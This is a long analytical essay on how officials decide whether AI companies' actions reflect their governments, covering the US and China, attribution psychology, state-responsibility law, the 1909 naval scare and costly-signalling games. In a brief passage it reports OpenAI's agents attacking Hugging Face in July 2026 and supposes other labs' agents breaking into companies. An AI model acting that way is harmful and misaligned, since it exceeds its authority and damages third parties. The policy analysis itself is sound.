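Chinese suspicion of American technology companies is older than frontier AI. In 2013 and 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. A member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering then warned that nearly 80 per cent of the equipment in China's main networks came from the American company Cisco, which he thought made NSA surveillance easier. Americans have made the same argument about Huawei, that a private supplier can give its government access to the networks it equips.

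Chinese commentators have described American AI companies in several ways, including as serving Washington's containment of China and as helping to write its AI rules. According to the Atlantic Council, some commentators on the Pentagon dispute thought that firms such as Anthropic had promoted AI as vital to national security to show their own importance, and had thereby strengthened the state's claim to control it. American officials have mostly described Chinese companies in one way, as instruments of the Party. American companies quarrel with their government in public, so Chinese writers have more material for different accounts.

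Washington's allies do not always clearly separate American firms from their government either. Edelman recalled that Europeans at the Munich Security Conference worried about depending on "American firms and American technology stack", which he described as more or less interchangeable in their minds. They feared that Washington could cut off a service their companies relied on, as it did with Anthropic's models that June.

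Pearson and colleagues found that the backlash against Chinese companies was concentrated in the major developed economies, and they cite a former Liberian minister who argued that African governments do not see China as an existential threat. How readily a country attributes a Chinese company's conduct to Beijing therefore depends on that country as well as on China.

### Character and circumstances

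In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writers' real opinions. Even when the students knew that a writer had been told which side to take, they tended to assume that the essay reflected the writer's own view. An American who takes a Chinese chatbot's censorship as proof that its maker is loyal to the Party may be making the same mistake, since Chinese law requires the censorship.

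In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies, Bertram Malle found that people tend to explain negative events by character when others are involved and by circumstances when they are involved themselves. The pattern reversed for positive events, and there was almost no difference overall. If governments judge each other this way, officials will see a rival's hostile act as typical of the rival and its friendly act as a response to pressure, much as Yarhi-Milo expects of hawks. Most of these studies were about individuals, so this is only suggestive.

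A July 2026 interview may show this pattern. Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called China's approach to AI state-led and said that Washington was leveraging its "incredible companies". He also defended the government's order against Anthropic's models, saying that Washington did not want cyberattacks on its own or its allies' infrastructure. He thus explained the American intervention as a response to a danger, while attributing China's approach to the nature of its system. China's commerce ministry did something similar that September, calling Chinese companies' distillation a neutral method and American companies' restrictions an abuse.

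Pearson and colleagues describe how such judgments can create a security dilemma. The financial crisis of 2008 and Snowden's revelations made Chinese leaders feel vulnerable, so they passed security laws, expanded the Party's role in companies and launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Foreign governments saw these measures as giving the Chinese state new ways to use companies against them. In 2018 Congress extended reviews of foreign investment from controlling stakes to much smaller stakes in sensitive technology, and Chinese investment in the American technology sector fell almost to nothing. Xi then told the country that having to rely on itself was "not a bad thing".

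This account depends on the claim that Beijing's motives were mainly defensive. Critics can dispute that, because Chinese officials also spoke of surpassing the West. The scholars interpret this nationalist language as meant mostly for Chinese audiences, which is itself an explanation by circumstances. A less sympathetic observer would take the language at face value. Even if the industrial plan was both defensive and meant to surpass the West, the cycle could still have worked as the scholars describe.

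Bias explains only part of the difference in attribution. A Chinese company that resisted officials would probably do so out of public view, so observers who hear of no dispute learn very little, and it is a mistake to treat the silence as evidence that the company and the state agree.

### Experiments on private and state-owned companies

Researchers have tested how the public judges Chinese companies, though mostly as investors. In *Investment Coalitions and Public Support* (2018), Yao and Zhang surveyed 956 people in Myanmar using eight descriptions of investment projects, which varied the company's ownership, whether its local partner had military ties, and how it dealt with residents. Respondents preferred Chinese companies that had civilian partners and consulted residents directly, regardless of who owned the companies.

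The Myanmar study also found that when Chinese and Japanese companies both worked with military partners and did not consult residents directly, respondents viewed the Japanese companies much more positively. The researchers concluded that people worried about Chinese companies with strategic and political motives. The study is weaker evidence about private ownership, because Yao and Zhang's policy brief refers to state-owned and private companies, while a working paper from the same project, Zhang and Yao (2018), describes the contrast as one between central and local state-owned companies.

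In another experiment, German respondents chose between offers to buy a company. They were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a Chinese offer than an otherwise identical one from the European Union, and 20 points less likely than an American one. A Chinese buyer had to save about 350 jobs to be as acceptable as a European or American buyer who saved 250. Respondents worried more about Germany's political autonomy than about its economy. In the control group, the extra penalty for state-owned Chinese buyers was too small to distinguish from chance, so private ownership did little to make respondents trust a Chinese company. The extra penalty was clearer only in the groups that received an experimental treatment.

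People outside the West also judge foreign companies by their governments. In experiments in the United States and China, Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017, *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*) found that people's views of foreign takeovers of domestic companies depended partly on how the buyer's home country treated foreign investors. In effect, respondents held a company responsible for its government's policy, which is the reverse of holding a government responsible for what its company does.

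Evidence about specialists is thinner. *Experts favor banning Huawei from US 5G market*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a survey of American national security and business experts. More than two-thirds wanted to keep Huawei, a nominally private company, out of American 5G networks. Twenty per cent of all respondents supported the ban but would still have let American companies sell Huawei parts. The survey had no question about an otherwise identical state-owned company, and an expert could support the ban because of what Beijing might demand of Huawei without believing that Beijing ran it. The most direct test would be an experiment in which officials judge the same AI release under different nationalities and owners, but none seems to have been published.

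### What unequal weights cost each government

Always reading Chinese companies as the state makes it hard for Beijing to disown their conduct. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an official pledge of restraint raised an undecided observer's belief that the government favoured restraint to 0.57. If the observer gives the company an attribution weight of 1, its announcement of a race lowers the belief to 0.40. Suppose Beijing then publicly disowns the announcement. This costs as little as the pledge did, so it gets the same probabilities, 0.8 from a restrained government and 0.6 from an unrestrained one:

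(0.40 × 0.8) / (0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.6) = 0.47.

The observer ends up slightly more suspicious than before the pledge. At a weight of 0.2, the same three events would leave the belief at 0.61. Even 0.47 is probably too favorable to Beijing, because an observer who is certain that the state runs the company may think the denial is a lie.

Washington has the opposite problem if observers give American companies a weight of 0. Even if Anthropic admits outside evaluators and Meta gives an open model extra safety training, a Chinese official's belief about the American government stays at 0.57.

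Attributing Chinese firms' actions to their government more readily than American firms' actions could be most dangerous after an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public argument was about one company's safeguards, and hardly anyone described it as an American attack. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had similarly broken into an American company, many people in Washington would have immediately suspected Beijing. Chinese officials might have known as little beforehand as American officials knew about OpenAI's agents, but their denials would have been hard to believe.

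## Signs that separate a state-directed move from a commercial one

An official judging a break-in by a foreign laboratory's agents would need better evidence than the laboratory's nationality. Some would be available within days, such as who paid for the work and whether the laboratory sells to its country's army. Other evidence would take months, such as whether officials later rewarded or punished the company. The official would also need to know how each of these signs can mislead and how to check it.

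### The four steps

The scale applied to the earlier cases describes what officials did about a particular act. One company can have acts on several steps.

| Step | What officials did | What the act reveals about their intentions |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed | Ordered or requested the act, and the company complied because of that | A choice the government made |
| State-enabled | Supplied money, protection or a specific permission that the act needed, without choosing the act | The kind of activity the government wants more of |
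| State-tolerated | Knew of the act, could have stopped it and let it go ahead | At most, that the government did not strongly object |
| Commercial | Nothing that changed the outcome | Very little |

Official help makes an act state-enabled only if the company could not have done it without that help. Otherwise the 400,000 Chinese firms with high-tech status would all count as state-enabled, and so would every American company that hires graduates of public universities.

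Whether a move counts as state-tolerated depends on how much power the government has to stop it. The White House has no lawful way to stop Dario Amodei from publishing an essay, so his essays are commercial. Chinese officials could stop almost any publication by a Chinese laboratory, so anything they know about and allow is at least state-tolerated, even if they have no opinion on it. An observer who treats toleration as halfway to direction will rate Chinese companies as closer to their government simply because that government has more power over them.

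### Money, shares and losses

Knowing who paid for an act is often the quickest way to find out who wanted it. The US National Science Foundation's $75 million grant to the Allen Institute is a clear example because it was for open models. State money that comes without a named purpose is much weaker evidence. In a 2024 working paper, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese government venture funds had put about $184 billion into more than 9,600 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Officials could hardly have chosen the products of so many companies. The funds also tended to back companies with weaker records than those backed by private funds, which suggests that some aimed to build up a local industry.

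An observer can check this sign by comparing the date of the payment with the date of the act. State investors supplied over a quarter of DeepSeek's second funding round, but that round came 21 months after the release of R1. Guarantees are harder to find than grants because the state pays nothing unless the company fails. According to The Wire China, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. The first sign of such a guarantee might be unusually cheap loans.

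Shares can give a government influence over a company's later decisions, but the size of the stake is a poor guide to how much. Washington's recent investments show this well:

- In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.
- In June 2025 it took a single "golden share" in US Steel. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.
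- In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth company MP Materials. It also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output for ten years, which probably affects its plans more than the shares do.

Ranking these deals by percentage stake would put US Steel last, although the president can block more there than at any of the other companies. The national AI fund's 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek is equally hard to judge without the shareholder agreement. American companies publish most such terms in securities filings, but the Chinese company registry lists only shareholders, not their private agreements. Kot adds that a state may conceal its role in a private company, or a new company may take over the business of one hit by export controls, and foreign officials can take a long time to find out.

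Private investors can also influence a laboratory's decisions. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly through credits for its own cloud service, which tie the laboratories to that service. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have made large investments in American laboratories. A laboratory that suddenly changes its chips or cloud provider may therefore be acting to please a shareholder rather than the government.

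A company that gives up profit for no reason of its own may be acting under official pressure. If a Chinese company in late 2026 had passed up the chance to buy Nvidia's scarce H200 chips at the normal price and trained its models on slower Chinese chips, the interests of its customers and shareholders would not have explained the choice. But companies also give up money for their own reasons. DeepSeek cut its prices to win users, and Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers out of conviction or caution. The best check is to compare the company with a competitor that faces the same market under a different government. A move that makes money can still be state-directed, because a state can make its requests profitable.

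### Dates and permissions

Companies and governments sometimes coordinate, and a release close to an official event may be a sign of it. It is also the sign most likely to appear by chance. Suppose a country holds six important AI events a year, and an observer is suspicious of any release within a week of one. Each event then covers 15 days, so the six cover 90 days, and about a quarter of unconnected releases would look coordinated. With twelve events, about half would.

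DeepSeek released R1 on the day its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier, and OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks after the White House endorsed open models. Both companies had begun the work long before. An observer who suspects state direction because of a release date can check when the company started preparing, and can count how many other releases coincided with no political event.

When a company needs official approval for a move, the approval is informative about the state's intentions only if officials sometimes refuse. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) lists model registration, cybersecurity reviews and the allocation of computing power among the ways Beijing can steer laboratories it does not own. If a regulator registers every applicant, registration shows only that the company applied. The US Commerce Department approved only about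 a quarter of the H200-class chips that companies asked to ship to China in the months to May 2026, so each licence reflected a decision. The refusal rate is therefore worth looking for, although governments rarely publish it.

### Customers, staff and foreign buyers

Military and police contracts show that a company already works with the state. According to Kot, observers see a company as more threatening the more often it supplies the military, but he distinguishes supplying the military from being controlled by the state. Private and state-owned companies can each specialize in weapons or in civilian goods.

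On the public evidence, American laboratories are closer to their government in this respect than Chinese ones are to theirs. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says Anthropic had placed engineers at the agency. It found no evidence that Chinese laboratories had been deeply involved in China's military industry. But Chinese military purchasing is much less open than American, so the lack of evidence is less informative there.

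A contract is evidence only about the work it covers. Anthropic was helping one part of the American security establishment while another part called it a supply-chain risk, and neither fact makes its essays official statements. Mentions of a company in military documents, like those an American official counted for DeepSeek, are weaker evidence than contracts. An observer needs the tender or the invoice to check whether the company itself provided a service.

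Limits on staff travel and foreign takeovers show that officials regard a company as a national asset. According to a press list from the Hoover Institution (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop the West acquiring its star start-ups. But governments also apply such limits to companies they do not run. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, although Washington did not direct US Steel's operations. An observer should check whether the limits apply to a whole industry or only to one company, and whether they began before or after the act in question.

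Rewards and punishments are the last sign to appear. A reward shows that officials liked the result, but they may have had no part in producing it, as when Xi received Liang Wenfeng four weeks after R1's release. A punishment is ambiguous until the company responds, so Anthropic's lawsuit was better evidence of independence than the blacklisting.

Several of these signs can also have the same cause. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, officials praised it, reportedly restricted its staff's travel and later invested in it, all of which could have resulted from the fame. Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that the state directed R1 at 0.20, then sees four signs, each twice as likely if it did. If the signs are independent, the odds rise sixteenfold and the probability reaches 0.80. If all four result from the same fame, they count only once and the probability rises to 0.33. Even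 that may be too high, because the company would have become famous no matter who directed the release. To find out who was behind an act, observers should rely mainly on signs that came before it. Later signs are better evidence about the company's next release.

### When private conduct counts as a state's in law

Lawyers face a similar question when one government holds another responsible for the acts of a private person or company. The standard answer is in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them as a statement of existing law.

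Under these rules a state does not normally answer for private conduct. Three exceptions matter for companies:

- Article 5 covers a company that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, while it is acting in that capacity. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Its use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not.
- Article 8 covers a company that is in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the act.
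- Article 11 covers conduct that a state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own. Verbal approval is not enough. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran, because its leaders both approved it and decided to continue it.

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility is hard to satisfy. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels, and even helping to choose their targets, did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. According to the commission, even a state-owned company's conduct is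 normally its own unless the state used its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

No public evidence would make the release of R1 an act of China under any of these articles. *China Daily*'s praise was only verbal approval, and a small minority stake bought seventeen months later is not control over the release. Among the AI cases, the closest match to Article 8 is Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable 5 model on a written US order. A lawyer would not need Article 8 there, though, because the order was already an act of the US government.

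Intelligence analysts can use a lower standard of proof than courts because they only have to advise on what may happen. A finding of legal responsibility entitles the injured state to demand reparation and take countermeasures, so a mistaken finding punishes a government for something it did not do. A court would not accept a 30 per cent chance that Beijing directed an intrusion as proof, but that chance is a good reason to strengthen a network's defences. The law also applies only to wrongful acts. Publishing a model usually breaks no international rule, so the legal question of who was behind it would not arise, though that may be an analyst's main concern. State-enabled and state-tolerated acts, which mostly fall outside Article 8, can still show what a government favours.

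In one respect, though, the law is broader than an analyst would want, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Under today's rules, Germany and the United States would have been responsible for what their agents did in Samoa in the 1880s, although the agents' behaviour was poor evidence of what either government intended.

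### The naval scare of 1909

The Anglo-German naval scare of 1909 is a good test of the signs because much of the suspicious activity took place in private shipyards, and historians can now compare what London believed with what was happening. Germany built its warships to a timetable published in its Fleet Laws, and Britain relied on that timetable to decide how many dreadnoughts it needed. Dreadnoughts were a new type of battleship so powerful that older ones were losing their value.

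Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the British Admiralty knew about German warship building. In the autumn of 1908 the German navy promised contracts for two ships to Schichau in Danzig and Blohm & Voss in Hamburg, months before it was due to place them on 1 April 1909. A Berlin newspaper reported early orders on 13 October, and the British naval attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the report. The following February Trevor Dawson, a director of the British arms company Vickers, saw from the ice in front of Schichau's yard that work on a large battleship had begun. He also reported that Krupp, which made the navy's guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as all the main British arms companies together used in a year.

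On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany might complete 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine, and might have 17 by April 1912 (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1909). He asked for four new ships and for power to order the parts of four more. Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, was more alarmed and reckoned that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten by December 1910, as The Spectator (1909) reported.

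The German government gave London a different account, which Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, relayed to the Commons on 29 March. Germany said it had promised two contracts early, on condition that its parliament granted the money. It also said it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. Grey admitted that the Admiralty had taken the two contracts as part of "a policy of general acceleration" (Hansard's *Vote of Censure*). Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, told the German parliament that he had wanted a better price. He said that if Schichau had begun early, it was to keep workers it would otherwise have dismissed.

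The German account proved accurate. Neither ship entered service early, and Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. It had 13 by the end of that year, going by commissioning dates.

British officials could have checked several of the signs at the time, with mixed results.

| Sign | What London had | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Military procurement | The navy had promised the contracts | Correct, and the strongest evidence of a state role |
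| Who paid | A member of the Admiralty board wrote that Berlin was lending the yards money; Tirpitz said that the navy would pay nothing before the parliamentary vote | The claims conflict, and London could not check either |
| Losses | Early work on the ships kept yards busy in a slump | A commercial motive that the Admiralty had probably heard by August 1908 |
| Timing | Orders about six months ahead of the published dates | Correct, but it did not mean early completion |
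| Permission | Schichau would not admit Dawson without the navy's written order | Heath saw concealment, but his own first refusal, in August 1908, came before the contracts |

Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to provide work. Such memories are unreliable, but Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, mentioned "slackness of work in German dockyards" in a letter ten days after the two men met. The Admiralty therefore seems to have had a commercial explanation before it had firm news of the contracts.

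On the four-step scale, the early promises were state-directed because the navy office made them. Schichau's early start was at most state-tolerated, if Tirpitz was telling the truth. The British government treated both as parts of one plan, then assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. It correctly identified who was behind the contracts but misjudged their purpose. The signs in the table help show who was behind an act, but an observer needs other evidence to learn its purpose.

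The best evidence was about production. According to Seligmann, German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship. Almost all the armour came from one combine, which usually delivered late. The Admiralty knew how good the factories were but seems to have known little about these delays. McKenna told the Commons that the Admiralty had known of Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8 and had seen no sign then that Germany would build ahead of its timetable (Hansard 1909). The factories looked threatening only after the news of the contracts.

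Historians still disagree about how sincere the Admiralty was. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians suspect that admirals used the scare to win money. Seligmann's evidence makes this unlikely for the main figures. McKenna, previously a strict economiser, risked his career by asking for more ships, and officers repeated the claims in private letters. Some of them also had reason to disbelieve Tirpitz, who had denied ordering ships ahead of the timetable until he had to admit it.

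Britain decided in July to build all four extra ships. According to The Spectator's summary, McKenna referred to an admitted acceleration by Germany, although Berlin had admitted only to the early contracts. Later in the year the government told Parliament that it had no further evidence of acceleration (Hansard's *German Shipbuilding Programme*). Grey had suggested a better check, a direct exchange of information between the two navies, perhaps through their attachés, because assurances passed from one ministry to another would never remove the suspicion.

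### The seven AI cases

The next table places one or two acts from each of the seven cases on the scale. The placements are judgements. High confidence means the main facts are public and support the same placement, medium means one important fact is disputed or missing, and low means a neighbouring step is almost as likely.

| Act | Signs that point to the state | Signs that point to the company | Step | Confidence |
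|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek publishes R1, January 2025 | A common tax status; an invitation from the premier | Hedge fund money; no state shareholder; chips bought from 2021 | Commercial | Medium |
| DeepSeek publishes V4, April 2026 | Runs on Huawei chips; reported travel limits on staff | Uncertain supply of American chips; no state shareholder yet | State-tolerated | Low |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | His passages on chips matched existing controls | The president opposed a slowdown | Commercial | High |
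| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Earlier military contract | Lost federal business; punishment; lawsuits | Commercial | High |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, June 2026 | Written order; threat of prosecution; lost sales | None, since the company thought the order mistaken | State-directed | High |
| Chinese laboratories use false accounts to copy Claude, 2025–26 | Official encouragement of distillation in general; an American claim that Beijing probably knew | Cheaper training; no known order | State-tolerated | Low |
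| Stargate, from January 2025 | White House launch; later help with permits | Private shareholders; construction under way since 2024 | Commercial at first, then partly state-enabled | Medium |
| Nvidia sells H200 chips to China, 2026 | Licences for about a quarter of the chips requested; a 25 per cent tariff | Nvidia lobbied for the sales and expected to profit | State-enabled | High |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Official endorsement of open models two weeks earlier | Plans announced in March; two delays of its own | Commercial | High |

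Confidence in R1's exact step is medium because officials may have known of the release and allowed it, which would make it state-tolerated. There is much less doubt that nobody in government ordered it.

The only state-directed act in the table is the American government's June order stopping a product that had already launched. The order became public within hours because Anthropic announced it. The table does not show that Washington directs its laboratories more than Beijing does, because a similar order to a Chinese laboratory would probably stay private, and the act would be listed as commercial or state-tolerated. Both low-confidence placements are Chinese for the same reason.

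Particular documents could change these classifications. V4 would move to state-directed if officials had told DeepSeek to make the model run on Huawei's chips first, and to commercial if the company's records showed that it had chosen those chips only because it could not get enough from Nvidia. For the false accounts, the most useful evidence would be about dates. Most of Alibaba's alleged campaign came after Washington's April message to Beijing, so the case that Beijing tolerated it is stronger than for the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February. That case would be stronger still if American agencies published the evidence behind their conclusion that the Chinese government was probably aware.

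## Whether a government can send a credible signal when firms control the frontier

A rival government has to work out who was behind past releases and break-ins, and also whether to believe promises about the future, such as a pledge never to use advanced AI to overthrow another state. Such pledges are hard to judge even when the state owns the technology, because civilian models are cheap to adapt for military use, as Hickey (2024) of OpenAI argued in *The GPT Dilemma*. When private companies build the models, the government also doesn't fully control the technology it is making promises about.

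### Four signals from a government that builds no models

A government without its own frontier models can still send all four kinds of costly signal. It can make a pledge that would be embarrassing to break, spend money up front, commit to paying for years, or put up something it gets back if it keeps its word.

| Kind | What the government controls | What a company can undo | What a rival can observe |
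|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Pledges, laws, votes in international bodies | It can release or sell what the pledge was meant to prevent, unless a law forbids it | The pledge and any law behind it |
| Sunk costs | Spending on laboratories that test models | It can keep its models away from them if testing is voluntary | Budgets and staff, but rarely test results |
| Installment costs | Inspectors and records of chips, paid for every year | It can move work outside the scheme or lobby to end it | Whether inspections continue, and their findings if the rival gets access |
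| Reducible costs | Money or chips that it owns and could forfeit | It can keep its own chips out of the deposit | The deposit, if a neutral party holds it |

A promise ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish the government for breaking it. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by doing so. Companies may also weaken a commitment before the government makes it. Lobbying reportedly cut the testing period in Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 from 90 days to 30 (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

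A government has most control over what it buys. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A government that wanted to commit to limits on its own use of AI would have had a reason to keep suppliers with strict terms, so a Chinese official could learn more from the directive than from a speech about restraint. However, American officials may only have wanted to set the limits themselves.

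Spending on test laboratories is a weak signal because a government with hostile aims also wants reliable models. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow written rules, which developers and governments want anyway. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. These are harder for a company to undo because it would have to break the law.

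CSET's installment costs include verification and tools that account for the chips in data centres. A rival would learn more from what inspectors found than from what the inspections cost. But the inspectors would have to enter company-owned buildings and examine work that the companies treat as trade secrets.

As an example of a signal with a reducible cost, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the US government broke its word. But companies own most of these chips. The Commerce Department can deny them export licences, but it would need a different power to order them to send chips abroad.

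### The games in *Demonstrating Restraint*

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. Their concern is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way on everything indefinitely. They do not assume that AI can provide one, but fear of one might lead a rival to attack before the United States became too strong.

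They model the problem as a game in four steps:

1. Chance makes the government either restrained or aggressive. The government knows which it is, and the rival knows only the odds.
2. The government chooses a signal of cost *m*, which can be zero.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which costs each side *c*, or waits.
4. If the rival waits, the government gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it costs the rival *V_B*, which is more than *c*. It is worth *V_D* to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the government holds back, neither side gains or loses.

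The four versions of the game differ only in when the government pays *m*.

| Kind of cost | Pays if the rival attacks | Pays if it uses its advantage | Pays if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | No | Yes | No |
| Sunk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducible | Yes | Yes | No |

In a numerical example of the games, each side loses 10 from war, an aggressive government gains 30 from using the advantage, and the rival loses 40 if it does.

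With tied hands and a penalty of 20, an aggressive government makes the same pledge as a restrained one, waits until it has the advantage, uses it, and is still 10 ahead after the penalty. The rival therefore learns nothing from the pledge. With a penalty of 30 or more, an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking the pledge, so both kinds of government make it and keep it. The rival can then safely wait, even though it still doesn't know which kind it faces. Reducible costs give the same result.

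Sunk and installment costs can't deter a government from using its advantage, because it pays them either way. They also can't show whether the government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose a restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would pay up to 40, because it would avoid the war and then gain 30 by using its advantage. It can therefore copy any signal that a restrained government is willing to send.

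In the basic versions, no kind of signal separates the two governments. Patell and Guest then suppose that an aggressive government also fears leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might catch up, and that this fear lowers its payoff by *r*. With this fear included, tying hands and reducible costs can separate the two if *r* ≥ *c* and *m* ≥ *V_D* + *c*. In the example, *r* must be at least 10 and the penalty *m* at least 40. Under these conditions, an aggressive government that signalled would either lose 10 or more by breaking its word or suffer the fear by keeping it, so it would do no worse by sending no signal and fighting early.

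These conditions are demanding, because an aggressive government would have to prefer immediate war to making a pledge and keeping it. The basic result is more useful: the penalty is so high that the government's type doesn't matter. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be that high. The gains from a decisive advantage might be enormous, and a country that had one would care much less what others thought of it.

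A restrained government can also become aggressive. In the paper's final model this happens with probability *p*, and the rival waits only if *p* is at most *c*/*V_B*, or 0.25 in the example. The paper applies this to the case where both kinds of government make the pledge. But a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter a restrained one that turned aggressive, so new leaders are a danger in that case only if they value the advantage more than the penalty. They are a greater danger where the rival relied on having told the two kinds apart.

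The hardest case is a rival that is very confident the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think a credible commitment would then be difficult, but possibly feasible with major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Their examples include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, or whether it would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until the rival caught up.

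### When a company holds the capability

Patell and Guest give three reasons for focusing on the government even though companies build the models. The government can buy what it needs from companies, it may become more closely tied to them, and rivals may believe the ties are close even if they are not. They cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

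Patell and Guest's games do not include a company. Adding one goes beyond their work, and the numbers here are again illustrative. If the penalty for a broken pledge is that a company loses chips or reputation, the government may feel only part of the loss. If it feels a fifth, the penalty has to be 150 instead of 30 to have the same effect on the government.

A company may also reassure a rival state by refusing to help its own government. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the government is aggressive, and that no pledge binds it. If the rival would lose 40 by waiting when the government is aggressive, its expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 40 = 16. It would lose only 10 by going to war, so it attacks. If it believes the company would successfully refuse half the time, the expected loss from waiting falls to 8, and it waits. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms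 could therefore have reassured Beijing more than a presidential pledge. But this would require every company with a comparable model to refuse, and OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon.

Companies also create a risk that no signal about the government's intentions can reduce. If there is a further 0.1 chance that a company's systems cause equally serious harm without any order, the combined probability is 0.28 and the expected loss from waiting is 11.2. The rival again chooses to attack, even though it expects the company to resist half of all aggressive orders. To reassure the rival, the government would have to show that it could prevent accidents.

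### What companies signal through their releases

CSET examined how companies signal caution when they release language models. Anthropic held back Claude until another company had launched a similarly capable product. CSET interpreted this as a willingness to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke, and classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a document on its risks, but CSET thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this sign of caution. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison.

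Because the companies bore the costs, these acts told a rival little about Washington.

According to *The Deferral Trap*, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave selected partners access so they could fix weaknesses before others learned to exploit them. By CSET's reasoning, this was a costly signal of caution. But the announcement also worried governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss reviving an emergency channel for AI.

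CSET noted that government and company messages can reinforce or contradict each other. They clashed in September 2026, when Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for shared rules a day after Trump rejected international control of AI.

The government's and the companies' signals matched better later in the autumn. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In December the companies that signed the White House Accord set a date for hiring outside auditors. Together these statements are somewhat more convincing than either alone, but a Chinese reader should not count them as independent evidence, because the companies had settled their dates with officials.

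### Binding companies by law

A government's promises would be more credible if its companies had to keep them too. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes what such laws could require. Companies would have to:

- notify the government before training a frontier model;
- report how they protect the model from theft;
- report large data centres and large foreign computing jobs;
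- share the results of safety tests.

Regulators could later gain the power to approve training runs and releases. A company that refused to take part could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because so few companies matter. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three suppliers, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An international agency would then monitor the national systems to give governments some assurance about one another.

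Such laws would give a rival more to observe than a pledge does, including refused approvals and court cases. They would also reduce the danger of accidents, which a pledge does not. But Belfield's proposals assume that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power, and he says the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

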